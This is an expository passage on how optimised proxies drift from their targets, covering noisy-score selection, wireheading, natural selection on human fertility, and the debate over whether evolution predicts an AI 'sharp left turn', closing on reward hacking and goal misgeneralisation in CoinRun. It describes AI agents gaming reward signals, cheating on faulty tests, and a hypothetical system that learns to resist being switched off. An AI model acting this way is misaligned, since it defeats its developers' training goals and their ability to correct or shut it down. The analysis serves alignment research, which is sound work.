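That changes if large errors are more common. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. An option that scores 4 now has an expected value of only about 0.57. The expected value is highest, at around 0.7, for scores between 2 and 3. It falls to about 0.2 for a score of 10 and approaches 0, the expected value of an option picked at random, as scores rise further.

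This happens because a huge error has become the most likely explanation for an extreme score. When both distributions are normal, a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from a value of 2 and an error of 2 as from a value of 0 and an error of 4, because two moderately unusual numbers are more probable than one very unusual number. With Cauchy errors, the comparison reverses at high scores. A score of 10 is about 69,000 times as likely to come from a value of 0 and an error of 10 as from a value of 5 and an error of 5.

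The result depends on whether value or error has the heavier tail. If exceptional value is more common than exceptional error, extreme scores mostly reflect real value, and picking the highest works well. The result also depends on value and error being independent. In this model, optimising a bad score only wastes effort, because the learner ends up with an average option. The learner does worse than average, as an animal that overeats can, only if the things that raise the score also reduce the value. For these reasons, some training methods limit how far an agent can push its score.

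Finally, a learner can act directly on its own reward signal. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever that sent an electric current into certain parts of their brains. In later experiments, hungry rats had a short period each day to choose between this lever and one that delivered food, and some chose the current and starved. The current produced the effect of a reward without anything that looked, smelled or tasted good, so it did not have to resemble food the way a bottle resembles a beetle.

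The rats could not have reached their own reward circuits unless an experimenter had implanted the electrode, but software can make this kind of access much easier. Besides the mirror that inflates an agent's empowerment, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes an "echo" command, which repeats whatever an agent types in a world of text and would bring its score close to the maximum. This is close to the beetle's mistake, since the command is a new option in the agent's world, but here the agent controls the input from which the program calculates its score.

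## How selection keeps drives tied to fitness

A male jewel beetle courting a bottle can't discover that its drive has stopped producing offspring. Selection can still correct the drive, but only in the population, over generations. Suppose some males give up on an unresponsive partner after a minute, while others persist for an hour. If the impatient males find more females and their sons inherit the impatience, later generations will waste less time on bottles without any beetle having learned to do so.

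If sons didn't inherit their fathers' impatience, or if all males were equally impatient, bottles could reduce the number of offspring in every generation without changing the drives of the next.

### How fast a better drive spreads

The time a better drive needs to spread depends on its odds, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. If carriers leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring, the odds grow by that factor each generation, so

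generations needed = ln(final odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(1 + *s*).

For an inherited trait to spread from 1% of a population to 99%, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to grow from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. With a 5% advantage per generation, like that of the forager's inherited taste, this takes about 188 generations (ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.05, or 9.19 ÷ 0.0488).

| Reproductive advantage | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years, at 30 per generation |
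|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 188 | 5,700 |
| 1% | 924 | 27,700 |
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 276,000 |

Bacteria that divide about every half hour go through 188 generations in four days. People reproduce far more slowly, so recent changes in how they live have barely begun to affect which gene variants are common. A variant that gained a 5% fitness advantage when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 would have grown from 1% of the population to about 1.1% by now.

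These times also apply only if many people already carry the variant. A new mutation starts in one individual, who may by chance have no children. Even if carriers average 5% more offspring than they need to replace themselves, with random variation around that average, the mutation dies out about 91% of the time.

### Existing variation in family size

Selection can act sooner when many small genetic effects already make people differ. Suppose adults have 1.6 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Larger families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child comes from a family of 1.6 + 1.3² ÷ 1.6, or about 2.66 children. Weighted by their number of children, parents have about 1.06 more children than the average adult.

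How much of this excess reappears in the next generation depends on *heritability*, the share of the variation between people that comes from inherited genetic differences. If heritability is 0.2, the expected gain is

0.2 × 1.3² ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.21 children per generation,

provided that the environment stays the same. At that rate, fertility would rise from 1.6 to 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable, in about 70 years.

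Older studies support a heritability of at least 0.2 for fertility. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) gives the usual range as 0.2 to 0.4. In an early estimate from 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had. But daughters can also learn from their mothers to want large families, so resemblance between relatives doesn't have to be genetic.

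More recent estimates are lower. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a British research database. Number of children had a heritability of 0.075, the lowest of the 34 traits in their main analysis. When they compared 171,446 pairs of relatives instead, they estimated its heritability at 0.152. With these figures, the expected gain falls to 0.08 or 0.16 children per generation, and the rise from 1.6 to 2.1 takes about 190 or 90 years, respectively.

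One reason for the difference may be that relatives share environments as well as genes. The essay *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that twin studies give heritability estimates about twice as high as those from the better molecular methods, averaged over many traits. According to the essay, estimates from the genomes of unrelated people can also pick up environmental effects. The lower figure for number of children is therefore not necessarily a minimum.

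Heritability can also change with the environment. Collins and Page cite research on Danish twins in which the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the shift to small families and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it. When sex regularly led to births, someone with a weak wish for children might have had as many as anyone else. Once people could choose their family size, differences in that wish began to affect how many children they had. A mismatch between drives and fitness can therefore expose heritable variation that selection can act on to reduce the mismatch.

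### Will selection raise fertility again?

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, criticised demographers for assuming that fertility decline is irreversible even though genes have some influence on reproduction. Collins and Page estimated the possible recovery by adding a heritability of 0.3 to the United Nations' method of forecasting population. In their model, world fertility still falls from 2.52 children per woman in 2010–15 to 2.21 at the end of the century, but without heritability it falls to 1.82. In Europe, fertility reaches 2.46 with heritability and 1.83 without it.

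Their model assumes that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The parents of the next generation then have exactly one more child than average, whatever the average is. In the model, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation in every country where it has finished declining, apart from random fluctuations. With Wainschtein and colleagues' estimates, the rise would be half or a quarter as fast.

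An earlier forecast of this kind has done badly so far. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2012) proposed that a then-recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad, selection-driven increase to above-replacement levels. Instead, Kearney and Levine (2026) report in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* that fertility in these countries has fallen to record lows. IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, reports unexpectedly steep declines even in the Nordic countries.

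This doesn't show that selection has stopped. A gain of 0.08 to 0.16 children per generation adds only about 0.04 to 0.07 children in 14 years, and a small change in customs or costs could easily hide that. The mistake was to attribute a short-term rise to such a slow process.

Cultural change can also keep lowering fertility faster than selection raises it. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups in India, defined by region, religion, education, and urban or rural home. In the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s. For a group that averaged 2.5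 children, such a fall would be half a child in one generation, three to six times the gain expected from selection.

Even a group with large families can shrink if too many of its children leave. In one of Arenberg and colleagues' examples, women in a high-fertility group average 1.2 daughters, and women in a low-fertility group average 0.33. In the high-fertility group, 80% of daughters stay, so each woman has an average of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 daughters who remain in the group. A quarter of the daughters from the low-fertility group join the high-fertility group, but this isn't enough to make up the loss. In the long run, the whole population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

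The result is sensitive to how many daughters stay, and the population would eventually grow if 82% stayed instead of 80%. Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion using a different model of cultural transmission, calibrated to American and global data. In their simulations, groups that have many children and keep most of them become a larger share of the population, and the population keeps growing. The disagreement is largely about whether such groups can keep both their high fertility and their members.

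New ways of life could also keep fertility low. Collins and Page describe a 2014 model by Kolk and two colleagues in which people inherit preferences from their parents but copy lifestyles from others. A low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly, then becomes less common as people who resist it have more children. If new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, fertility may never fully recover. Collins and Page accept that this could happen, but suggest that the descendants of people who had large families despite careers and contraception may also resist similar influences in future.

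*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) uses only each country's past record to project fertility. It projects only a modest rise where fertility is lowest and further decline in countries just above 1.5 children per woman, which would make very low fertility more common by 2038. We can infer little from this about selection over centuries, and few countries have had low fertility for long enough to test any long-run forecast.

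Selection favours any inherited difference that raises reproduction, so if fertility does recover, the cause could be earlier childbearing or carelessness with contraception as easily as a stronger wish for children. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, a review, describes a genetic study of 785,604 Europeans that looked for variants linked to childlessness or number of children. The study found 43 regions of the genome, with links to the timing of puberty, first birth and menopause, and to sex hormones and endometriosis.

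Some biologists expect selection to become less effective at preserving the physical ability to reproduce, a danger Aitken (2024) calls the "post-transition trap" in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*. A couple who want two children can often have them even if their fertility is below average, so selection removes fewer of the mutations that reduce it. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, argue that the trap has already begun and that a few generations are enough for it to matter. The mechanism is plausible, but showing that it works this fast would require direct genetic evidence, because lifestyle and pollution could also reduce fertility.

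### Drives that back each other up

Selection doesn't need to correct a drive that has stopped leading to reproduction immediately if another drive still does. Human reproduction involves a desire for sex, attachment between partners, a wish for children, and tenderness towards infants. When contraception separates sex from births, people who want children can still choose to have them. Someone who didn't plan to have a child may still become devoted to the baby.

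How much protection several drives give depends on whether reproduction needs all of them or only one. Suppose each of three drives fails in 10% of people, independently of the others. If any one drive is enough, reproduction fails in only one person in 1,000, but if all three are needed, it fails in about 27% of people. Human drives are a mixture of these two cases. A wish for children can make up for sex that no longer leads to births, but tenderness towards infants can't make up for a failure to conceive.

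The failures may not be independent either, since a long education can delay both marriage and parenthood. A good backup can also weaken selection on the drive it protects, much as good instincts shielded bad evaluations from selection in Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures. The weak human wish for children may be an example, since sex used to produce large families without it.

Drives can also protect fitness by changing with an animal's condition and age. Hunger fades after a meal, which usually keeps an animal from overeating. Many birds lose interest in mating outside the breeding season. Pacific salmon spend years growing at sea, then stop feeding, swim upriver, spawn and die. A salmon that always kept its options open would stay in the ocean and leave no descendants, but a drive that appears at the right age makes salmon give up those options to breed.

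These adjustments depend on cues such as day length, body fat and a full stomach, and new conditions can make the cues misleading. For instance, food with many calories in a small volume may leave someone hungry after eating more than enough. Flexible drives therefore handle changes that were common in the past better than new ones.

### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

Some genes spread even though they harm the animals that carry them, because they get into more than their usual share of offspring. A parent with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half of its offspring. Suppose a gene gets into 90% of them instead, but makes each carrier leave 20% fewer offspring. If animals normally leave two offspring each, then while the gene is rare, each carrier leaves 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44 carriers, where a normal gene would leave one, so the gene spreads quickly.

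Now suppose a gene elsewhere in the genome stops the cheating. Without this suppressor, 90% of a carrier's offspring inherit the cheating gene, so their average reproduction is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 of normal. With it, only half inherit the cheating gene, and the average is 0.90. The suppressor therefore raises the average reproduction of a carrier's offspring by nearly 10%. Once suppressors are common, the cheating gene leaves only 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 copies per carrier and declines.

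Suppression of cheating genes keeps the spread of most other genes tied to the reproduction of the whole animal, so selection on those genes favors the same useful drives. But suppressors have to arise by mutation, and they don't spread much until the cheating gene is common enough to do harm.

Selection gives a population less protection against a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone. Suppose carriers leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, perhaps because they take food from their neighbours. As the gene becomes common, fighting over food reduces everyone's reproduction, by 20% once all animals carry it. Carriers always leave more offspring than the non-carriers around them, so the gene still goes from 1% to 99% in 188 generations. By then, the average animal leaves 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before. If the population had only been replacing itself, it would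 now shrink by 16% per generation unless lower numbers eased the competition. A suppressor might not spread, because an animal that stopped taking food would lose its advantage and still suffer from its neighbours.

Species or local groups with such a gene may die out more often than others, so selection between them can favour restraint. This selection is usually much slower than selection within them. If a species lasts a million years and a generation takes 20 years, selection within the species has 50,000 generations to act before it goes extinct.

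### Is mismatch rare?

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, calls such overlapping safeguards a "defense in depth". He expects every layer to fail in many people, perhaps most, but thinks this doesn't matter as long as the species succeeds. Some people already consciously try to have as many descendants as they can. He argues that if the other layers failed too often, genes that promote this behavior would become more common.

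The modern decline in births partly supports Cannell. Contraception lets billions of people have sex without having children, yet many still choose to have them. So far, this backup desire for children has produced families that are often too small to replace the population, but it has not failed completely. Cannell also points out that people have known about some forms of contraception for at least 5,000 years, so the human drive to reproduce has been tested for much longer than the pill has existed. The earlier methods were an easier test, though, because they were less reliable and less widely available.

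Cannell's larger argument is that if intelligence tended to separate drives from fitness, intelligent species would often have died out. We might then expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that had stopped reproducing, and we don't. But the lack of ruins is evidence only if other species reached a similar level of technology, and as far as anyone knows, none did. Human survival so far is also weak evidence, because we could not be asking the question if our lineage had died out. Cannell acknowledges this bias in the human case, which is why he relies on the missing ruins.

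The same bias affects judgements about other animals. Suppose a hundred species each meet a new trap. Thirty die out, and selection corrects the drives of the other seventy. A biologist who arrives later finds only the survivors, whose drives work well, and could easily conclude that such traps are harmless. Fossils of the extinct species may show when they disappeared, but rarely what the animals wanted.

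Anyone who looks only at well-adapted survivors can also underestimate how much reproductive failure the correction required. A variant with a 5% advantage takes 188 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, and non-carriers make up half the population on average during that time. They leave about 4.8% fewer offspring than carriers, so the missing offspring add up to 188 × ½ × 0.048, or about 4.5 times the number that a whole generation of carriers would produce. With a 1% advantage, the total is almost the same, because the variant takes about five times as long to spread. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane described this loss, known as the cost of selection, in 1957. Developers who retrain an AI system, by contrast, can change the drives of a single learner without discarding it.

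So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Cannell's. Serious mismatches are probably rare in lineages that have lived in similar conditions for a long time, because selection has had time to remove them. We can't infer from this how often drives fail when conditions are new, or how many lineages fail to recover.

### When correction is quick, slow or absent

Selection corrects a drive fastest when its mismatch with fitness greatly reduces reproduction, many animals already carry a better version of the drive, and generations are short. It works slowly when the harm is small or the better version still has to arise by mutation. Selection has almost no effect on harm that comes after an animal has finished reproducing and helping its relatives. In very small populations, chance can overwhelm selection. As a rough guide, among 50 breeding animals, an advantage of less than 1% makes little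 difference to which variants survive.

Rapid environmental change can cancel selection's correction of drives. If a variant has a 5% advantage over a rival for ten generations, its odds relative to that rival grow by 63%. If conditions then change and the rival has the same advantage for ten generations, the odds return to where they started.

A population can also die out before selection finishes correcting its drives. Suppose a trap reduces reproduction to 0.8 offspring per animal in a population of 10,000, except among the 1% with a drive that avoids the trap, which leave 1.05. The population falls for about 22 generations, to around 370 animals, and then grows again because four-fifths of the survivors now have the better drive. In a population of 100, only one animal would have that drive at the start, and 91% of the time its line would die out along with the rest of the population.

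## Whether the human case counts as failed alignment

AI researchers call a system *aligned* when it pursues what its designers want it to pursue. Some treat human evolution as a warning, because selection favoured ancestors who left descendants yet led to people like the banker, who understands reproduction but prefers her career. Others consider it a great success because there are now eight billion people. The two sides agree on most of the facts about people but disagree about what those facts imply for AI.

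### The argument from evolution

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives a well-known version of the warning. It amounts to this:

1. Natural selection kept or discarded our ancestors' traits according to inclusive fitness.
2. It produced people who want food, sex and much else for their own sake, and who didn't start wanting fitness once they could understand it.
3. Acting on these wants mostly promoted fitness while people had few options. When people became capable enough to invent things like condoms, the wants and fitness came apart.
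4. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.
5. So an AI system that behaves well in training may want something its developers don't, and the difference will appear when it becomes much more capable.

Soares expects the change to be abrupt. He thinks that at some point a system's abilities will start to work far outside its training conditions, in many fields at once, but its good behaviour won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument, and they returned to the human case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

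They expect abilities to carry over better than motives because feedback from the world corrects mistaken beliefs. In a passage quoted by Byrnes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Yudkowsky points out that a system with a false belief makes bad predictions, so training can fix the belief. But a system with the wrong goal may make no mistakes during training, as long as the goal leads to the right actions there.

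Soares imagines a company that trains a system in video games to let certain characters remove it from play. The system learns to comply, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. But being switched off would interfere with almost any goal, so Soares expects a more capable system to start resisting.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Soares observes that clever people often want more accurate beliefs, but don't want to rewire their brains to enjoy a meal only when it helps them reproduce. Byrnes adds that if people really wanted fitness, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

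The argument is harder to test than you would expect from its premises. Soares says he won't be reassured by AI systems that answer moral questions well, because a system can learn the answers without being motivated by them. He might change his mind if there were a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed important thresholds of ability without a left turn. But he expects little further warning before the turn, so sceptics may not be persuaded until it is too late.

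### Motives or outcomes

Cannell thinks Soares is judging evolution by the wrong standard. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he compares Soares to an engineer who criticises one detail of a design and ignores how well the whole design works. Cannell says that if a typical species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He would count a score of zero, meaning extinction, as failure, because extinction is what people fear from AI.

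On this view, it doesn't matter that people lack a desire for fitness. Cannell suspects that a mind that wanted only fitness would have been a bad design, which fits the forager's difficulty in learning from births. Byrnes attributes a similar view to Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk. Most people still want children, and if their descendants settle other planets, human reproduction will have succeeded on a far larger scale.

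Humans have clearly succeeded in scale, since they and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, according to *The Selfish Machine*. But weight is a flawed measure of success. One commenter on Cannell's essay suggests measuring evolutionary success by a species' total body mass, and notes that cattle are then more successful than humans, because we breed them for food. By that measure, human intelligence has greatly benefited cattle, but people who want AI to go well for humanity presumably hope for a better outcome than cattle have had.

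In Cannell's account, evolution's overlapping safeguards protect the species even when they fail in many individuals. A population of AI systems might have similar protection. Suppose each system gives a weight of 0.1 to human welfare and a weight of 1 to some private goal, and the private goals are unrelated. Across *N* systems, the concern for humans adds up to 0.1 × *N*, while the private goals partly cancel and add up to only about √*N*. The private goal outweighs concern for humans by 1 to 0.1 in a single system, but across 10,000 systems concern for humans outweighs the private goals by about 1,000 to 100.

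The calculation depends on the systems having different private goals. Ten thousand copies of one system would have the same private goal, so nothing would cancel, and that goal would win by 10,000 to 1,000. Humans vary far more than copies of a program, so even if Cannell is right about our species, we can't assume the same protection would apply to AI.

### Gene copies or relative frequency

Cannell's score also may not measure what selection favours. TekhneMakre, a commenter on his essay, tests this with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy of it makes all members of the species, carriers or not, reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse, so its carriers have somewhat fewer offspring but every copy helps the whole species reproduce.

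Suppose gene A, like the gene for taking neighbours' food, gives its carriers 5% more offspring but gives everyone 20% fewer once all animals have it. Gene B gives its carriers 5% fewer offspring but gives everyone 20% more once all animals have it. Each gene's effect on everyone is proportional to how common the gene is. Half of the animals start with gene A, and half, chosen independently, start with gene B.

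As before, the effects on everyone don't change which gene spreads. The odds of carrying A are multiplied by 1.05 each generation, and the odds of carrying B by 0.95. After 100 generations, about 99% of animals have A and fewer than 1% have B.

Suppose animals with neither gene would just replace themselves. If every animal had B and none had A, the population would grow by 14% per generation, because 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14. Selection instead moves the population towards a state where every animal has A and none has B, in which it shrinks by 16% per generation.

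The example supports using relative frequency rather than total number of copies to measure what selection favours within a population. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* similarly argues that selection in sexual species depends on a gene's share of the species' descendants, not on how many descendants the species has.

B can still spread under Hamilton's rule if its benefits go mainly to relatives who also carry it. TekhneMakre also says that selection comes closer to favouring total copies while a species is expanding into an unfilled niche, though the niche soon fills. But in the calculation above, A spreads even in a growing population, because everyone still shares the harm equally.

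Cannell replies that gene A may fail in the long run if it does too much damage, and that selection on larger groups has produced defences against such genes. TekhneMakre answers that selection within species is much stronger. He also accuses Cannell of picking an extreme result of a search and deciding afterwards that it had been the goal.

Another commenter finds the relative measure absurd because it would give a perfect score to a gene that spread to every member of a species while reducing the population from a million to ten. If the species then died out, the score would be undefined. This example shows that selection can favour something no sensible designer would want, but it doesn't show that selection favours total copies.

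Relative fitness averages 1 across a species however many members it has. Eight billion people are therefore not a high score on the measure in premise 1, and a large human population isn't evidence that selection produced what it was selecting for. Cannell says that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, but it does require one that a whole species can do well on. His measure, total success, is closer than relative success to what developers want from AI, because they care about how things turn out overall.

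### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, another writer whom Byrnes discusses, rejects premise 1. He holds that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself the thing selected. *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) offers some support. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, and that this explains why the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness.

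Suppose a moth breeder likes pale moths, so she lets all of the pale ones breed but only half of the dark ones. If each moth that breeds leaves four offspring, pale moths have an average fitness of 4 and dark moths 2. These values measure how strongly she favours pale moths, but she is selecting for colour, not fitness. If her taste changes next year, the values will change too.

On this view, selection favoured particular desires, including the desire to have sex and to look after children, and people still have them. A company that trains an AI system to care about people is selecting for something more like parental care than fitness. Parental care has survived farming, cities and computers, so the human case might even be weak evidence that good motives last as abilities grow. A company can also keep its target constant, whereas the traits that natural selection favours can change, as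 when moths do better dark while soot covers the trees and pale once the air clears.

The breeder differs from nature, though, because her preference for pale moths is what makes them fit. In nature, dark moths spread in a sooty wood because birds catch fewer of them. The favoured colour changes, but survival and reproduction explain each change, so it is reasonable to treat them as what selection was "for", even if nobody intended it.

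The survival of our drives is also compatible with the pessimistic argument, since an unchanged drive can have different results in new conditions. Family size is harder to judge because people limited their families long before modern contraception, and some foragers killed or abandoned newborns they couldn't support. People have always weighed children against other things, and a small family may sometimes have been best for a forager's fitness. But in the Uppsala records, people who had fewer children also had fewer descendants for as long as researchers could follow them. So even if people weigh children as they always have, the results for fitness have changed.

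Sotala's argument works best for drives that aim at something close to the result evolution selected for. Parental care still benefits children, but desire for sex no longer reliably produces them. This difference gives developers a reason to train directly for what they want where they can, but they can't use it to judge whether they have succeeded.

### Training as selection or as a lifetime

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes premise 4. Selection shaped our genes, which provide reward circuits and rules for learning, and each brain then learned its own wants from experience. AI training instead repeatedly adjusts the system itself according to how it behaves. Pope argues that we should expect evolution's two-stage process to produce a gap between human wants and fitness, and that we can't infer anything about AI training from that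 gap.

He also denies that a person's behaviour today shows what happens when a trained system enters a new environment. A child raised in a modern city learned her wants there, unlike a forager who has moved to one, so she is more like a new system trained on different data.

Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one update to the genes. Most animals' learning is lost when they die. If humans pass on even one part in 10,000 of theirs, Pope estimates, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, but culture could still be much faster than genetic evolution even if the real ratio were far below 100,000.

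He argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve of wasted learning because they already spend most of their computing power on training large systems. To repeat what happened in evolution, they would have to build a learner whose training signal leaves out human goals, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the process that built it, and then leave it unsupervised, which he says would be an obviously dangerous design.

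Critics have questioned both parts of this argument. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, and some brain cells in monkeys respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. If passing on knowledge brings such huge gains, it is odd that other species gained so little from it. Perhaps human culture had to cross some threshold before ideas could build on one another. If so, we don't understand the human jump well enough to rule out a similar one in AI.

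Pope's conclusion that evolution provides *no* evidence also seems too strong. If humans had become capable very gradually and had consciously pursued fitness all along, people worried about AI would have had some reason to relax. The opposite result must then be some reason for concern, though it may be a very small one if training and selection have little in common.

One commenter on Soares's post makes a fairer version of Pope's point, arguing that any method that solves alignment will have to exploit some difference between evolution and AI development. Pointing to the human case therefore doesn't help tell a good proposal from a bad one.

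Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism and suggests a different comparison, in which training corresponds to a human lifetime.

| In the human case | If training is like selection | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | The programmers' design work |
| Inborn drives | Part of the trained system | The reward function |
| Learning during life | Something the system does after training | Training |
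| An adult's wants | The system's goals | The system's goals |

The lifetime comparison seems better for systems that learn from a reward function, because it compares their learning with a person's learning. But Byrnes doesn't think it removes the problem. He imagines a designer called Ev, who invented human drives 100,000 years ago because she wanted people to have high fitness. She tested her design in Africa, made some adjustments and left.

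When Ev returns in 2025, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and hormones to prevent pregnancy. The drive for novelty she gave them, meant to make them explore their surroundings, now keeps some of them indoors exploring video games. She never gave people a desire for fitness itself. This made little difference in Africa, but it matters much more now that people can remake their environment.

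Byrnes argues that Ev would be surprised, and that people who design an AI system's rewards might be too. He doesn't claim that she would be disappointed. If future doctors replaced human DNA with another molecule that can't cause cancer, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about DNA in particular. Her original design would have been the same either way.

Developers have advantages over Ev because they can test systems, look inside them and supervise them, whereas she was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes thinks supervision is an especially important difference. One of his commenters adds that Ev gave people only a few crude desires, while language models learn from millions of accounts of how people felt, as well as legal judgments and works of philosophy. This should make it easier for a system to understand what people want. But, as Soares said about moral questions,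 a system that understands what people want may still not want it too.

### Whether drives drift further as ability grows

A simple model helps explain the disagreement about greater ability. Suppose an AI system moves the world a distance *d*, at an angle θ to the direction its designers want. The benefit to them is *d* cos θ. With *d* = 1 and an angle of 30°, the system provides 0.87 units of benefit. If greater power raises *d* to 100 and the angle stays the same, it provides 87. But if the angle also widens to 100°, it does 17 units of harm.

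Both sides could accept this formula. Soares expects the angle to widen because a capable system will reconsider habits that get in the way of its goals. Byrnes expects the same because people generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on them, so they keep creating options that nobody tested their drives against. He also thinks culture tends to find things that satisfy inborn drives more directly, such as ice cream and social media. In January 2025, he judged that publicly available AI systems could not yet do all three steps to any significant degree, which on his view made their good behaviour weak evidence about later systems.

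The optimistic case, which Byrnes credits partly to Beren Millidge, is that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Byrnes says he has no idea how to make a devastating plague, for example, but is firmly against making one. If a system learns to share human preferences, those preferences could guide it in situations where no human would know what to do.

Pope adds evidence from engineering. He lists eight methods for aligning AI systems and eleven recent advances in ability, and doesn't expect any advance to ruin any of the methods, although some methods would need adjustment. He suggests testing random pairs of one method and one advance. These tests would be useful, but the advances on his list are improvements such as more efficient training, so we wouldn't learn much from them about a system that invents new options for itself.

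Pope also thinks rapid progress could happen if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. He considers the second route riskier, because a system that keeps choosing what to learn from could gradually move away from human values, though he thinks people can manage the risk.

The human record suggests that our drives have diverged from fitness without working against it overall. Contraception and costly schooling have weakened the link between our drives and births, but most people still have children, and richer Swedish men still have more children than poorer ones. This is mixed evidence for Soares's argument, which depends on a large divergence. It isn't very reassuring either, because people are still gaining new options, which could widen the gap.

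### The missing ruins

Cannell's best evidence that drives rarely diverge too far from fitness is the lack of ruins from species whose intelligence led them to stop breeding. The strength of this evidence depends on λ, the expected number of other species that have reached advanced technology. If a fraction *f* of those species stopped breeding and died out, and we would have found the ruins of half of that fraction, the chance of finding no ruins is about e^(−λ*f*/2).

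If λ is 5, the chance of finding no ruins is about 78% when only a tenth of such species die out and 11% when nine-tenths do, so finding none would be good evidence for Cannell's view. If λ is 0.1, the chances are 99.5% and 95.6%, so finding none would be almost no evidence either way.

λ is probably small, because we don't find surviving technological species either. If five others had reached this stage and only a tenth of them had died out, we would expect to share the planet with four or five. The evidence is harder to interpret because an earlier civilisation might have stopped ours from arising, and then we wouldn't be here to notice it.

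Extinction by low fertility would also take a long time. Suppose women everywhere had 1.6 children on average, replacement required about 2.1, and selection did not raise fertility. Each generation would be 76% as large as the last, and a population of eight billion would take about 58 generations, or over 1,700 years, to fall to 1,000. The contraceptive pill has existed for less than 70 years, so even if our drives were going to fail completely under modern conditions, there would still be billions of people today.

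### What survives the concessions

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee problems and change how they train a system. Cannell accepts that evolution's safeguards fail in many individuals. Pope says it is very important for researchers to measure how much advances in ability interfere with alignment. Byrnes doubts that we can learn much from evolution about any particular training method, but still leans towards pessimism.

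All of them could accept that a process can select for a result over a very long time and still produce minds that don't want it. They could also accept that those minds may promote the result reliably until they get new options, so good behaviour under familiar conditions isn't enough to show what they want. People are a clear example, whether or not we call them a failure of alignment. But we can't infer from one species, shaped by a process unlike AI training, how often training will have the same outcome or how much harm the resulting systems would do. Experiments on the systems themselves are a better guide to both.

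## What training has made AI agents pursue

Suppose a company trains a language model to write programs and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of tests. By the end of training, its code passes nearly all the tests. The model's goal may be to write working code, as the company intended, or to produce something that correlated with reward, such as code that looks professional. Its goal may also be the reward itself, in which case it writes working code because that usually earns a high score.

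More passed tests won't show which of these motives the model has. Suppose an observer gives the intended motive a probability of 60%, the desire for professional-looking code 30% and the desire for reward 10%. If all three lead the model to pass every test, a million passes should leave these probabilities unchanged. Now suppose the model gets a faulty test that it can pass only by cheating. If the three motives would make it cheat 5%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively, a single instance of cheating changes the probabilities to about 14%, 43% and 43%.

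Training has the same limitation as the observer, which is why Yudkowsky expects it to correct false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the first experimental examples, using simple video games (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The training levels varied a good deal, but the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

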